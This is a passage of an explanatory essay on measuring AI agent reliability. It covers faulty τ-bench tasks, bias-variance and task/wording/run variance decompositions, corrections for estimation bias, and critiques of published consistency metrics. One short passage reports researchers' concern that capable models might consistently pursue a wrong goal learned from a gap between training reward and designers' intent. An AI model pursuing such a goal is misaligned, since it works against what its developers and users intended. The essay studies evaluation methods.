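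Such shares depend heavily on what is compared. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, differ widely in ability. There were only two scaffolds, which gave the agent the same tools and differed mainly in the format of its tool calls. Comparing a scaffold that has a calculator with one that doesn't would probably have given the scaffold a larger share. The scaffold's 1.5 percent share is good evidence that switching between two common formats changes little, but it doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that work on scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' failures.

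In another experiment, which is closer to a test for capability limits, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. In procedural domains, such as training a model to predict the properties of materials, agents succeeded more often than usual after receiving only one or two steps. In chemical analysis and in planning how to synthesise a molecule, they improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, which suggests that a bad start was not the main problem in those domains.

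In two of the hypothesis-driven domains, pass^k fell below 5 percent by the time k was between four and six, but this does not necessarily mean that the agents had reached a capability limit. An agent with a 47 percent chance of succeeding on each task also has a pass^4 of about 5 percent. A low pass^k shows that an agent is unreliable, but only a low pass@k over many runs suggests that it cannot do the task.

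### Faulty tasks that look like limits

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, the answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped airline scores at roughly 70 percent. They also found that 31 of the 50 instructions were too vague, such as one that told the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file. After they corrected the tasks, GPT-5's score with the same scaffold rose from 45.3 to 78.9 percent, which means that more than half of its apparent failures had come from the benchmark.

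Princeton University's agent leaderboard now has two versions of these tasks. The best score is 58.8 percent on *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes all 50 tasks, and 83.1 percent on *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the 24 with known faults. Each page lists thirteen agents, which average 44 percent on all the tasks and 62 percent on the clean ones. If both pages list the same agents, they averaged about 25 percent on the faulty tasks. Many of the faulty tasks could therefore be passed. When an instruction is vague, the simulated customer may happen to give the right detail in one run and not in the next, which makes a faulty task look like one the agent can sometimes do.

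Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before they learned of the earlier audit, and found faults in 25. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies an average of 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks.

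Their method of finding suspect tasks is useful for other benchmarks. They looked for tasks where the agents' combined success rate was below 5 percent, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Failures caused by a true capability limit should become rarer as agents improve, so the second pattern is especially suspicious. Language models then judged, without seeing the official verdict, whether the agent's result deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

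Yao and colleagues' original τ-bench is now officially outdated. In March 2026 its maintainers released τ³-bench, which has corrected task sets.

τ-bench may be an extreme case. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five other benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0 percent. In 16 runs the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in seven the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. The rate varied from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows, to five of 23 on both WebArena and AssistantBench, which test agents on websites. The sample contained only recorded failures, so it cannot show how many recorded successes were wrong.

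### Splitting error into bias and variance

Instead of classifying tasks one by one, researchers can ask what share of an agent's total error is consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this with a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct answer. Variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent part. They measure variance across repeated attempts by one fixed model, whereas statisticians usually measure it by retraining a model several times.

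For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues apply the decomposition to each automated test that the agent's code has to pass. If the code passes a test with probability p, the terms are

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the variance, so its share of the error is p. Over many tests, the share is Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a success on another run.

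Applied to whole tasks, the formula gives 58 percent for the invented cancellation agent with sampling noise and 50 percent for the one with computational nondeterminism. It gives 0 for both the agent with input sensitivity and the agent with a capability limit, because all their failures recur when the same request is repeated. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, the pass@5 and pass^5 that Bjarnason and colleagues report imply a share of between 11 and 15 percent, so most of that agent's failures would have recurred.

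Multiple-choice questions are more complicated because a model can vary between different wrong answers. With the squared-error version of the measure, a model that guesses evenly among four options gets an error-incoherence of 50 percent. A model that chooses evenly among only the three wrong options gets 33 percent. A high value on such questions can therefore come from ignorance, and does not show that the model could have answered correctly.

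### What varied between the attempts

The source of the variation differs between the experiments. On GPQA and MMLU, each question came with ten different sets of worked examples, and the model answered three times with each set, so the variance combines sampling randomness with the effect of changing the examples. On the SWE-Bench-Verified coding tasks and a set of questions about AI safety, the model received the same input 30 times. For models on hosted services, computational nondeterminism also contributes to the variation between repeated runs.

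This choice affects what counts as consistent. The invented agent that fails on "call off" has an error-incoherence of 0 if every customer keeps the same wording. If each run instead draws "cancel" with a probability of 60 percent and "call off" with 40 percent, every task succeeds 60 percent of the time and the error-incoherence rises to 60 percent, even though the agent is the same. Hägele and colleagues report separately how often an answer to a GPQA question changed because of sampling and because of context, but their main figures pool the two.

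### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and type of task. On SWE-Bench-Verified, it rose with the number of actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this trend. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although accuracy was similar in both groups. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because an unusual early step could lead to both more reasoning and an unusual answer. In the coding tasks, the limits of 250 messages and one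 hour may also have cut off some of the longer runs.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not. In a separate experiment with tiny models trained to imitate a mathematical optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew.

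Wrong answer keys may explain part of the result for easy questions. The researchers assume there are none. But if a key is wrong, a strong model gives the correct answer every time and the measure counts it as a consistent error. As a model improves, such questions make up more of its remaining errors, so error-incoherence falls for a reason unrelated to the model's consistency.

Averaging several answers reduced the variance on GPQA in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for questions, but an agent cannot repeat an action such as cancelling an airline booking and average the results.

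### Objections to the measure

Critics point out that the share of error due to variance does not measure how much error there is. An agent that fails each task one time in a thousand, at random, has an error-incoherence of 99.9 percent. An agent that always fails the same half of its tasks scores 0, though it is far less dependable. Calling the first agent incoherent is misleading in ordinary English. Hägele and colleagues reply in a revised summary that they care mainly about what the errors look like, "rather than how frequently they occur". They have also changed their term from "incoherence", used in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, to "error-incoherence" in a later version of the paper. One of the researchers has added, in an online reply, that a small error is still less worrying if it is mostly variance, because the failures are then less likely to serve one wrong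 goal.

Another complaint is that the first presentation overstated the link between larger models and inconsistency. The revised summary calls the relationship "inconsistent", which fits the results better.

Error-incoherence does not automatically rise with difficulty. Under the formula for pass-or-fail tests, if all tests are equally hard and the pass probability p falls from 80 to 20 percent, failures increase but error-incoherence also falls from 80 to 20 percent. This counters some critics' argument that the rise with difficulty is trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes.

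More seriously, the measure pools failures with different causes. An agent may forget an instruction from early in a long conversation in some runs, and never look up a fact it needed in others. Both add to the variance, but forgetting calls for a reminder, while the missed lookup calls for a habit of checking. One could separate them by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the failure disappears. The reminders in Cuadron and colleagues' scaffold do something similar, and they helped. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanisms behind their results.

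The consistent part of the error can also have different causes, such as missing knowledge, a faulty answer key, an unlucky wording that never changes, or a model that pursues the wrong goal. A high share of bias shows that failures repeat under the conditions tested, but not why. Consistent failures are not necessarily rare when that share is low. If an agent has an error of 40 percent and a tenth of that is bias, the consistent part is 4 percentage points.

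The tasks were also a weak test for wrong goals, because nearly all of them had a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful gap between what training had rewarded and what its designers wanted. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models become more capable if there were such a gap.

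## How to separate the sources of variation

Splitting error into bias and variance shows how much of an agent's error recurs when someone repeats the same input, but not whether a recurring failure comes from the task or from one particular wording. To find out, an evaluator needs a crossed design, which runs every task in several wordings and every wording several times. The evaluator can then divide the variance of the results into parts due to the tasks, the wordings and the runs.

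### Task variance, wording variance and run variance

Let pᵢⱼ be the success probability for task i in wording j, pᵢ the average of these probabilities over the wordings of task i, and p̄ the average over all tasks. Someone who picks a task, a wording and a run at random sees a success with probability p̄, so the total variance of the outcome is p̄(1 − p̄). Its three parts are

task variance = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

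wording variance = average of (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ)²

run variance = average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

Task variance measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. Wording variance measures how much the success probability changes when a task is reworded, averaged over the tasks. Run variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success probability over repeated runs of one task and wording, averaged over all tasks and wordings.

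To see that the parts add up to the total, use the rule that a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

task variance = average of pᵢ² − p̄²

wording variance = average of pᵢⱼ² − average of pᵢ²

run variance = p̄ − average of pᵢⱼ²

When one adds the three lines, the averages of pᵢ² and pᵢⱼ² cancel, which leaves p̄ − p̄², or p̄(1 − p̄).

Suppose an agent succeeds on one task with probability 0.9 in one wording and 0.7 in another, and on a second task with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The task averages are 0.8 and 0.3, and the overall average is 0.55. Task variance is then 0.0625, wording variance 0.025 and run variance 0.16. They add up to 0.2475, which is 0.55 × 0.45.

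Romanou and colleagues derive the same three parts for Brittlebench, but they ran each variant only once, so they could give only an upper bound on the variance due to wording. They report a temperature of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 but no temperature for GPT-5, so the bound may be looser for GPT-5.

Wang splits the variance into only two parts, differences between questions and differences between answers to the same question, and mentions prompt formatting as a possible source of the second. In a two-part split, the effect of wording counts as task variance if each task keeps one wording, and as run variance if the wording changes with every run, as it does with τ-bench's simulated customer.

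### Three agents that all score 60 percent

Take a single task, so that there is no task variance, and three invented agents with the same average score.

| Agent | Success probability | Wording variance | Run variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 in every wording | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 1 in 60 percent of wordings, 0 in the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.9 in half of the wordings, 0.3 in the other half | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

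For agent C, each wording's success rate is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so the variance between wordings is 0.3², or 0.09. Its run variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15.

An evaluator who draws ten wordings at random and runs each once will see about six successes from agent A, B or C. For all three agents, each result is a success with probability 0.6, independently of the other results, so the data follow the same distribution and no statistical method can tell the agents apart from these data.

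Repeating one wording many times is also misleading. Agent B gives the same result every time, so it looks either flawless or incapable, with a 40 percent chance that the evaluator picked a wording on which it always fails. Agent C appears to have a steady success rate of either 90 or 30 percent, depending on the wording.

Running each of several wordings more than once distinguishes the agents. Two runs of the same wording have the same outcome with probability 0.52 for A, 1 for B and 0.70 for C. For two runs in different, randomly chosen wordings, the probability is 0.52 for all three. The wording variance is half the difference between an agent's two probabilities. This comparison needs only two runs per wording, provided there are enough wordings.

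The difference matters to anyone who retries after a failure. In three attempts with the same wording, A succeeds at least once 94 percent of the time, C 83 percent and B 60 percent. If the user rephrases the request at random each time, all three succeed at least once 94 percent of the time.

### Why observed differences between wordings are too large

A natural way to estimate wording variance is to run each wording R times, compute the share of successes for each wording, and take the variance of these shares. The result is too high on average. The observed share for wording j is the true probability plus an error:

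p̂ⱼ = pⱼ + eⱼ

The error comes from having only R runs, and its variance is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/R. It is as likely to push one wording up as another, so it adds to the spread:

expected variance of the observed shares = wording variance + run variance / R

With five runs per wording, agent A appears to have a wording variance of 0.24/5, or 0.048, although its true value is zero. This is a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily see 40 percent success with one wording and 80 percent with another, and conclude that the second is the better prompt. The estimate for agent B is still its true value of 0.24, while the estimate for C is 0.12 instead of 0.09. With one run per wording, the formula gives 0.24 for all three.

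Only more runs per wording reduce this bias, and with 20 runs it is still 0.012. Adding wordings does not help, because a thousand wordings with five runs each would give a very precise estimate of 0.048 for agent A.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in estimates of how much models differ in ability. Estimated abilities vary more than true abilities because each estimate contains some error. A longer benchmark largely corrects this, since every model answers more questions, but it does not correct estimates of how a particular model interacts with a particular question, because each such pair still has only one answer.

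The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample from a larger set and that the evaluator computes the sample variance of the K observed shares, dividing by K − 1. If the evaluator is interested only in those K wordings, the divisor is K instead, and the excess is slightly smaller, at (K − 1)/K times the run variance divided by R.

### The correction

Since the excess depends on run variance, and repeated runs of one wording reveal run variance, an evaluator can estimate the excess and subtract it:

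corrected wording variance = S² − average over wordings of p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/(R − 1)

S² is the sample variance of the observed shares. The divisor is R − 1 rather than R because the observed p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ) is slightly too small on average. The correction needs at least two runs per wording, because with one run the divisor is zero.

Suppose agent A attempts the task five times in each of five wordings and succeeds 5, 2, 3, 1 and 4 times. The observed shares have a variance of 0.10, the subtracted term is 0.04, and the corrected estimate is 0.06. In another evaluation of the same agent, the counts are 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3. The variance of the shares is then 0.02, the subtracted term is 0.056, and the corrected estimate is −0.036.

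An estimate of a variance can be negative even though the true variance cannot. In the second evaluation, the five shares happened to lie closer together than sampling randomness alone would usually put them with five runs per wording. Estimates for agent A fall on both sides of zero and average zero over many evaluations, so the correction is unbiased.

Evaluators should average estimates over tasks before replacing any negative value with zero. Replacing a negative estimate for a single task brings it closer to the true value, but doing so for many tasks biases their average upward, because the positive errors remain and the negative ones disappear. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of this effect in simulated data where the true value was zero. Setting every negative item estimate to zero cut the average squared error for single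 items by 38 percent, but raised the squared error of the average over 50 items about eightfold. If the final average is negative, reporting it as zero does little harm, though readers can learn more about the noise from the raw figure.

### A control with identical prompts

Feng and colleagues developed their correction for language models that act as judges, reading two answers to a question and picking the better one. They also tested it on real output in a case where they knew the right result. They took 50 pairs of answers and labeled the prompts as if there were six wordings, but sent identical text under every label, so any apparent effect of wording had to be measurement error.

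The judge was Qwen3.6-27B at temperature one. With two calls for each label and each order of the two answers, the uncorrected estimate was .0406. After correction it was −.0053. With four and then eight calls, the uncorrected estimate shrank towards zero, as the formula predicts, and the corrected one stayed near zero. (The scale differs a little from the one used above. It allows for four verdicts, including ties and invalid replies, and for a judge with only two verdicts it would give twice the variance.)

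The size of the error also fits. In a separate set of calls on the same 50 pairs, the run component was .1957. Because each label had four calls, two for each order, and the six labels form a fixed list, the expected excess is 5/6 × .1957/4, or .041.

This bias can reverse a comparison. On the same 50 pairs, this time with six formats that actually differed and four calls for each format and order, the uncorrected estimate of prompt sensitivity was higher for Qwen3.6 (.0251) than for Gemma-3-27B (.0193). After correction, Qwen3.6 was at .0052 and Gemma-3 at .0177. The bias raised Qwen3.6's estimate much more because about three quarters of its total variation came from repeated calls, compared with less than a tenth of Gemma-3's. The reversal is solid for these 50 pairs, but the ranking might not hold on other material, because the interval for the difference just reaches zero when it allows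 for a different choice of pairs.

Feng and colleagues also ran every prompt with the two answers in both orders, which added answer order to the decomposition. For Gemma-3, answer order accounted for .110 of a total of .160, far more than prompt format did. The same method works for any factor that an evaluator can vary systematically, but it requires more runs.

### Lower temperature moves variance from runs to wordings

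Run variance and wording variance both depend on temperature, so neither is a fixed property of the model. In the earlier example, an agent picks the right first token with a probability of 51 percent under one wording and 49 percent under the other. At temperature one, the run variance is 0.2499 and the wording variance is 0.0001. With greedy decoding, the run variance is zero and the wording variance is 0.25, so the total is still 0.25.

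Feng and colleagues observed such a shift in Qwen3.6, using 40 answer pairs, 48 wordings of the instructions and four calls for each combination of wording and order. When they lowered the temperature from one to zero, the run component fell from .354 to .006, while the corrected wording component rose from .011 to .054. Further collections with new answer pairs and wordings showed the same rise. Gemma 4 also became more consistent between calls and more dependent on the wording, but the change was much smaller.

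The uncorrected measure was .0546 at both temperatures, because the excess from repeated calls happened to fall by as much as the true effect grew. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that temperature did not affect sensitivity to wording.

In Qwen3.6 the total fell, unlike in the two-token example, because the model preferred the same answer under many wordings and gave it more often. These figures do not carry over to agents, because a judge gives one short verdict and an agent takes many steps. The arithmetic still applies to agents, so wording variance measured at temperature zero describes an agent's behavior only at that temperature.

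### Prompts, models and repeated answers in a creative task

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the shares of variation depend on what one measures. The researchers used 10 prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers from each model to each prompt, 12,000 in total. An automatic scoring system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured fluency by counting the ideas in each answer.

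| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt was one of the two largest influences on how original the ideas were, but had almost no influence on how many there were. Both scores come from the same answers, so a statement such as "prompts explain a third of the variance" means little without the name of the score.

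The 36 percent also includes more than wording variance in the sense used here. Only four of the prompts were minor variations on the basic one: a paraphrase, a change of format, a change of order and a version with typing errors. Five others each changed the strategy, by giving an example, suggesting ways of thinking, telling the model to avoid generic ideas, asking for reasoning in steps, or assigning the model a highly creative persona. Telling a model to avoid generic ideas is asking for originality, which is the quality being scored. The five changes add information or criteria, so they are not admissible rewordings, and the share due to wording alone may be much smaller than 36 percent.

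The shares also depend on which models are tested. The 12 models ranged from Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, to Gemini 3 Pro, and each ran with its provider's default settings. Differences between models don't matter to someone who has already chosen one. Without those differences, variation between repeated answers accounts for 18 percent of the remaining variance in originality and 69 percent in fluency. Someone who compares two prompts by counting the ideas in one answer to each would therefore be measuring mostly chance.

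The experiment used only one task, so its results include no variance between tasks. Another object might suit some prompts or models better than a plastic bottle does.

### Generalizability theory

Test designers faced this problem before language models existed, when several examiners graded the same students on several tasks. Their general method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It estimates how well a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions the researcher would accept just as readily. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method for language models that grade foreign learners' English.

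The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, which for Kishore is the learners' answers. Conditions that may vary, such as prompts, models and runs, are called facets. The researcher then defines which prompts and models are acceptable. Kishore stresses that this is a decision about substance. For example, a set of nearly identical paraphrases will hide a real effect.

The theory then writes each score as a sum of effects. For an agent with tasks, wordings and runs, this would be

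score = overall average + task effect + wording effect + effect of this wording on this task + run effect

If the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add. The wording variance in the three-part decomposition combines the variances of the plain wording effect and the combined effect of task and wording. The plain wording effect is a shift shared by all tasks. For example, typing errors might lower the agent's score by five points on every task. The combined effect arises when a phrasing helps on one booking and hurts on another. A benchmark average shows the shared shift, but the combined effect largely cancels out.

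If the same kind of wording change applies to every task, an evaluator can use one run per wording to estimate the average shift in scores across tasks, because random variation between runs averages out over hundreds of tasks. The average losses in Brittlebench are therefore sound even without repeated runs. But one run per wording cannot separate a wording's effect on a particular task from the random variation in that run. If each task has its own unrelated set of paraphrases, there is also no separate shared shift to estimate.

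Kishore shows with simulated data why agreement between runs is poor evidence of a dependable score. Three simulated models grade 120 answers with four versions of the instructions, five times each. For any one model and version, agreement between the five runs is excellent, at .91 to .94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when one compares scores from different models and versions, the share of variance that reflects real differences between the answers is only .74. The quirks of a given model and prompt are the same in every run, so repeating the run makes them look like real differences between the answers.

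The theory assumes that the chosen wordings are a random sample of the acceptable ones, unless the researcher declares them fixed and limits the conclusion to those wordings. It also assumes that scores are evenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

A variance estimated from a handful of conditions is also very uncertain. With four versions of the instructions, Kishore estimates the shared effect of the prompt at 0.053, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Haase and colleagues report a much narrower interval for the effect of prompts on originality, from 35.8 to 37.1 percent, but they obtained it by resampling the answers within each combination of model and prompt, so it applies only to the ten prompts and twelve models they tested. Even if those ten prompts were a proper random sample, the variance for prompts in general would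 be uncertain by a factor of two or three.

The theory also does not reveal an error that all conditions share. Kishore built one into the simulated data by making every model score longer answers higher. The decomposition counted this preference as real differences between the answers, and the error was found only by comparison with human graders. In an agent benchmark, a faulty answer key would similarly add to task variance, because the affected tasks would fail in every wording and every run.

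### Mixed models for pass-or-fail results

Pass-or-fail results fit the sum of effects badly, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. An agent that already succeeds 98 percent of the time cannot gain five points from a better wording. A generalized linear mixed model deals with this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For tasks and wordings, such a model could be

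log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + tᵢ + wᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, tᵢ the effect of task i, and wᵢⱼ the effect of wording j on that task. Evaluators usually assume that the tᵢ and the wᵢⱼ each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they estimate the width of each curve. Run variance needs no separate term because each outcome is a random draw with probability pᵢⱼ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes using statistical models of this family for AI evaluation and applies them to 22 language models and three sets of questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that type. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy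 is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. Two language models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the data don't show which is better on all questions of that type.

NIST's version separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, but has no separate part for wording. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives an example from two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on both sets. They were more consistent on each question in the table set than in the logic set, but their performance varied more from question to question. The averages don't show this difference, as with agents A and B.

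Such a model uses all the data together, so if an evaluator has only three runs of some wording, the results for other wordings help to judge how far that wording's true probability is likely to lie from the average. Mixed models also work when some runs are missing. When Kishore deleted 3 percent of the simulated ratings at random, no variance estimate changed by more than .001. According to NIST, mixed models often give narrower confidence intervals than simple averages do, and the intervals are correct if the models' assumptions hold.

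Those assumptions are stronger than those of the three-part decomposition, which holds for any set of probabilities. Agent B violates them because an agent that always succeeds or always fails has infinite log-odds. Agent C has only two levels of success, which is far from a bell curve. NIST notes that the models offer some ways to check their assumptions, but a check needs enough runs to show the pattern.

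The same effect on the log-odds scale can also correspond to different changes in success probability. A wording that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a success probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 95 percent only to 98 percent. A large wording effect on the log-odds scale can therefore matter little in practice for an agent that nearly always succeeds. Shares of variance on the log-odds and probability scales are not comparable, so a report should state which scale it uses.

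A model of this kind needs repeated runs to estimate the width of the curve of wᵢⱼ. With one run for each task and wording, the outcome depends only on the average of the possible probabilities, so any width fits the data equally well once the evaluator adjusts the other terms. Software may still print an estimate, but it comes from the model's assumptions.

### What stays together in the run variance

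Run variance includes anything that can differ between two runs with the same task and wording, including the environment and the grading. The four invented cancellation agents from the beginning show what the decomposition can and cannot do. The table assumes that every task appears in both wordings, with "cancel" in 60 percent of cases and "call off" in 40 percent.

| Cause of failure | Task variance | Wording variance | Run variance |
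|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 0.007 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Computational nondeterminism | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Input sensitivity | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Capability limit | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |

Input sensitivity and capability limits can now be distinguished from each other and from the other sources. Faulty tasks would also add to the first column, and an agent that failed every task would have no variance. Sampling noise and computational nondeterminism still share a column, and more runs or wordings would not separate them. Their figures differ slightly because of the invented success rates.

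To separate sampling noise from variation in the server's computation, the evaluator needs to control the server and keep the tools and grading fixed. If the server's software computes every request the same way regardless of load, and each run uses a new random seed, the remaining variation comes from sampling. At temperature zero on an ordinary server, the variation comes from the computation, as does the run component of .006 that Feng and colleagues found for Qwen3.6 at that temperature. Subtracting this .006 from the .354 at temperature one would not give the sampling noise at temperature one, because changing the temperature also changes the probability of each verdict.

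If the evaluator reuses one seed on a deterministic server, agent A will succeed all five times on about 60 percent of the wordings and fail all five times on the rest. The correction then subtracts nothing, and agent A looks exactly like agent B.

Customers of a commercial service cannot control the server, and the provider may also change the model during the evaluation. If they test one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, such a change will look like an effect of wording. If they instead test the wordings in random order over the whole period, most of the change's effect will appear as run variance.

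Even when an evaluator can control both the seed and the server load, the run variance may not divide into a separate share for each. Suppose that the slightest disturbance sends an agent's run down a new path, and that 60 percent of paths end in success. The run variance is then 0.24 whether the evaluator varies only the seed, only the load, or both, so removing one cause would not make the agent more predictable.

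## Agent studies of repeatability and rewording

A fully crossed design is slow and compute-intensive for agents, because one run can take minutes and dozens of model calls. Rabanser and colleagues used a partly crossed design, in which they repeated and reworded every task but apparently did not repeat each rewording.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their release dates run from March 2024 to May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions for a general assistant that has to browse the web, read files and run code. A grading program compares the agent's short answer with the correct one. The other consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed an audit for errors. Each benchmark had a single scaffold, and the agents worked under four conditions:

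- Repetition: five runs of each task in its original wording.
- Rewording: five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user.
- Faults: timeouts, server errors and similar failures, injected into tool calls with a probability of 20 percent.
- Changed formats: the same information under different field names, with dates and times written differently.

After each run, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the record of the run for broken rules. The researchers used all of this data to compute twelve metrics, which they grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

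### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is a task's share of successful runs. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. A task's score equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance of its run outcomes, so the score falls from 1 to 0 as the variance rises from 0 to its maximum of 0.25.

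An earlier version of the paper calculated consistency with a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five attempts. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. Consistency scores quoted from that preprint are therefore too low and not comparable with the current ones.

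The table gives exact values from the dashboard. The GAIA values come from *Benchmark*, Princeton's *Provider* and Princeton's *Agent*. The values for two OpenAI models on the airline tasks come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In the last three columns, 1 is the best possible score.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Fault robustness |
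|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Across all 15 models, outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84, which Rabanser and colleagues call modest. They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order varied more. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so these figures may not hold for later models.

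Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that solves half the tasks can score anything from 0 to 1. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The weakest agent on GAIA solves 12.9 percent of the tasks, so it could not have scored below 0.55. It scores 0.84, level with the best in the table, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time.

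This casts some doubt on the study's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so two runs can differ in more ways. That may be right, but a small model that fails most tasks would look consistent anyway.

The score also depends on the number of runs. With K runs per task, its expected value exceeds the true value by (1 − true value)/K. An agent that tosses a coin on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Princeton accepts this because it intends the score to describe the runs that took place, not estimate a long-run rate.

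The airline figures do not fit the five runs described in the paper. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 comes to 79.5 percent. Three runs give 78 results, and 62 successes out of 78 is 79.5 percent. GPT-5.5's unrounded consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs, with mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 fits mixed results on six. If there were three runs, the two models' consistency scores differ because of a single task. Corrected for the number of runs, GPT-5.5's consistency would be about 0.74.

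### What temperature zero leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that sampling would not cause the variation they measured. Six of the 15 models, including o1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are reasoning models with no temperature to set, so they ran these with the providers' defaults. Those defaults presumably include random draws, which would add sampling noise to the six models' consistency scores that is mostly absent from the scores of the other nine.

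This makes the comparison between the two groups hard to interpret. Reasoning models were more reliable overall but showed no significant gain in consistency on τ-bench. Reasoning may not help there, or the extra sampling noise may have hidden the gain.

For the other nine models, some of the remaining variation also comes from non-computational sources, since GAIA agents use the live web and a language model simulates the customer in τ-bench. The paper mentions different random seeds for the five runs, but a seed has no effect under greedy decoding. Temperature zero may also have changed the accuracy of some agents, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. And when two tokens are nearly tied, it lets a change in wording switch the choice completely from one to the other. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their results may overestimate the reliability an agent can achieve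 if it needs a higher temperature to do its best work.

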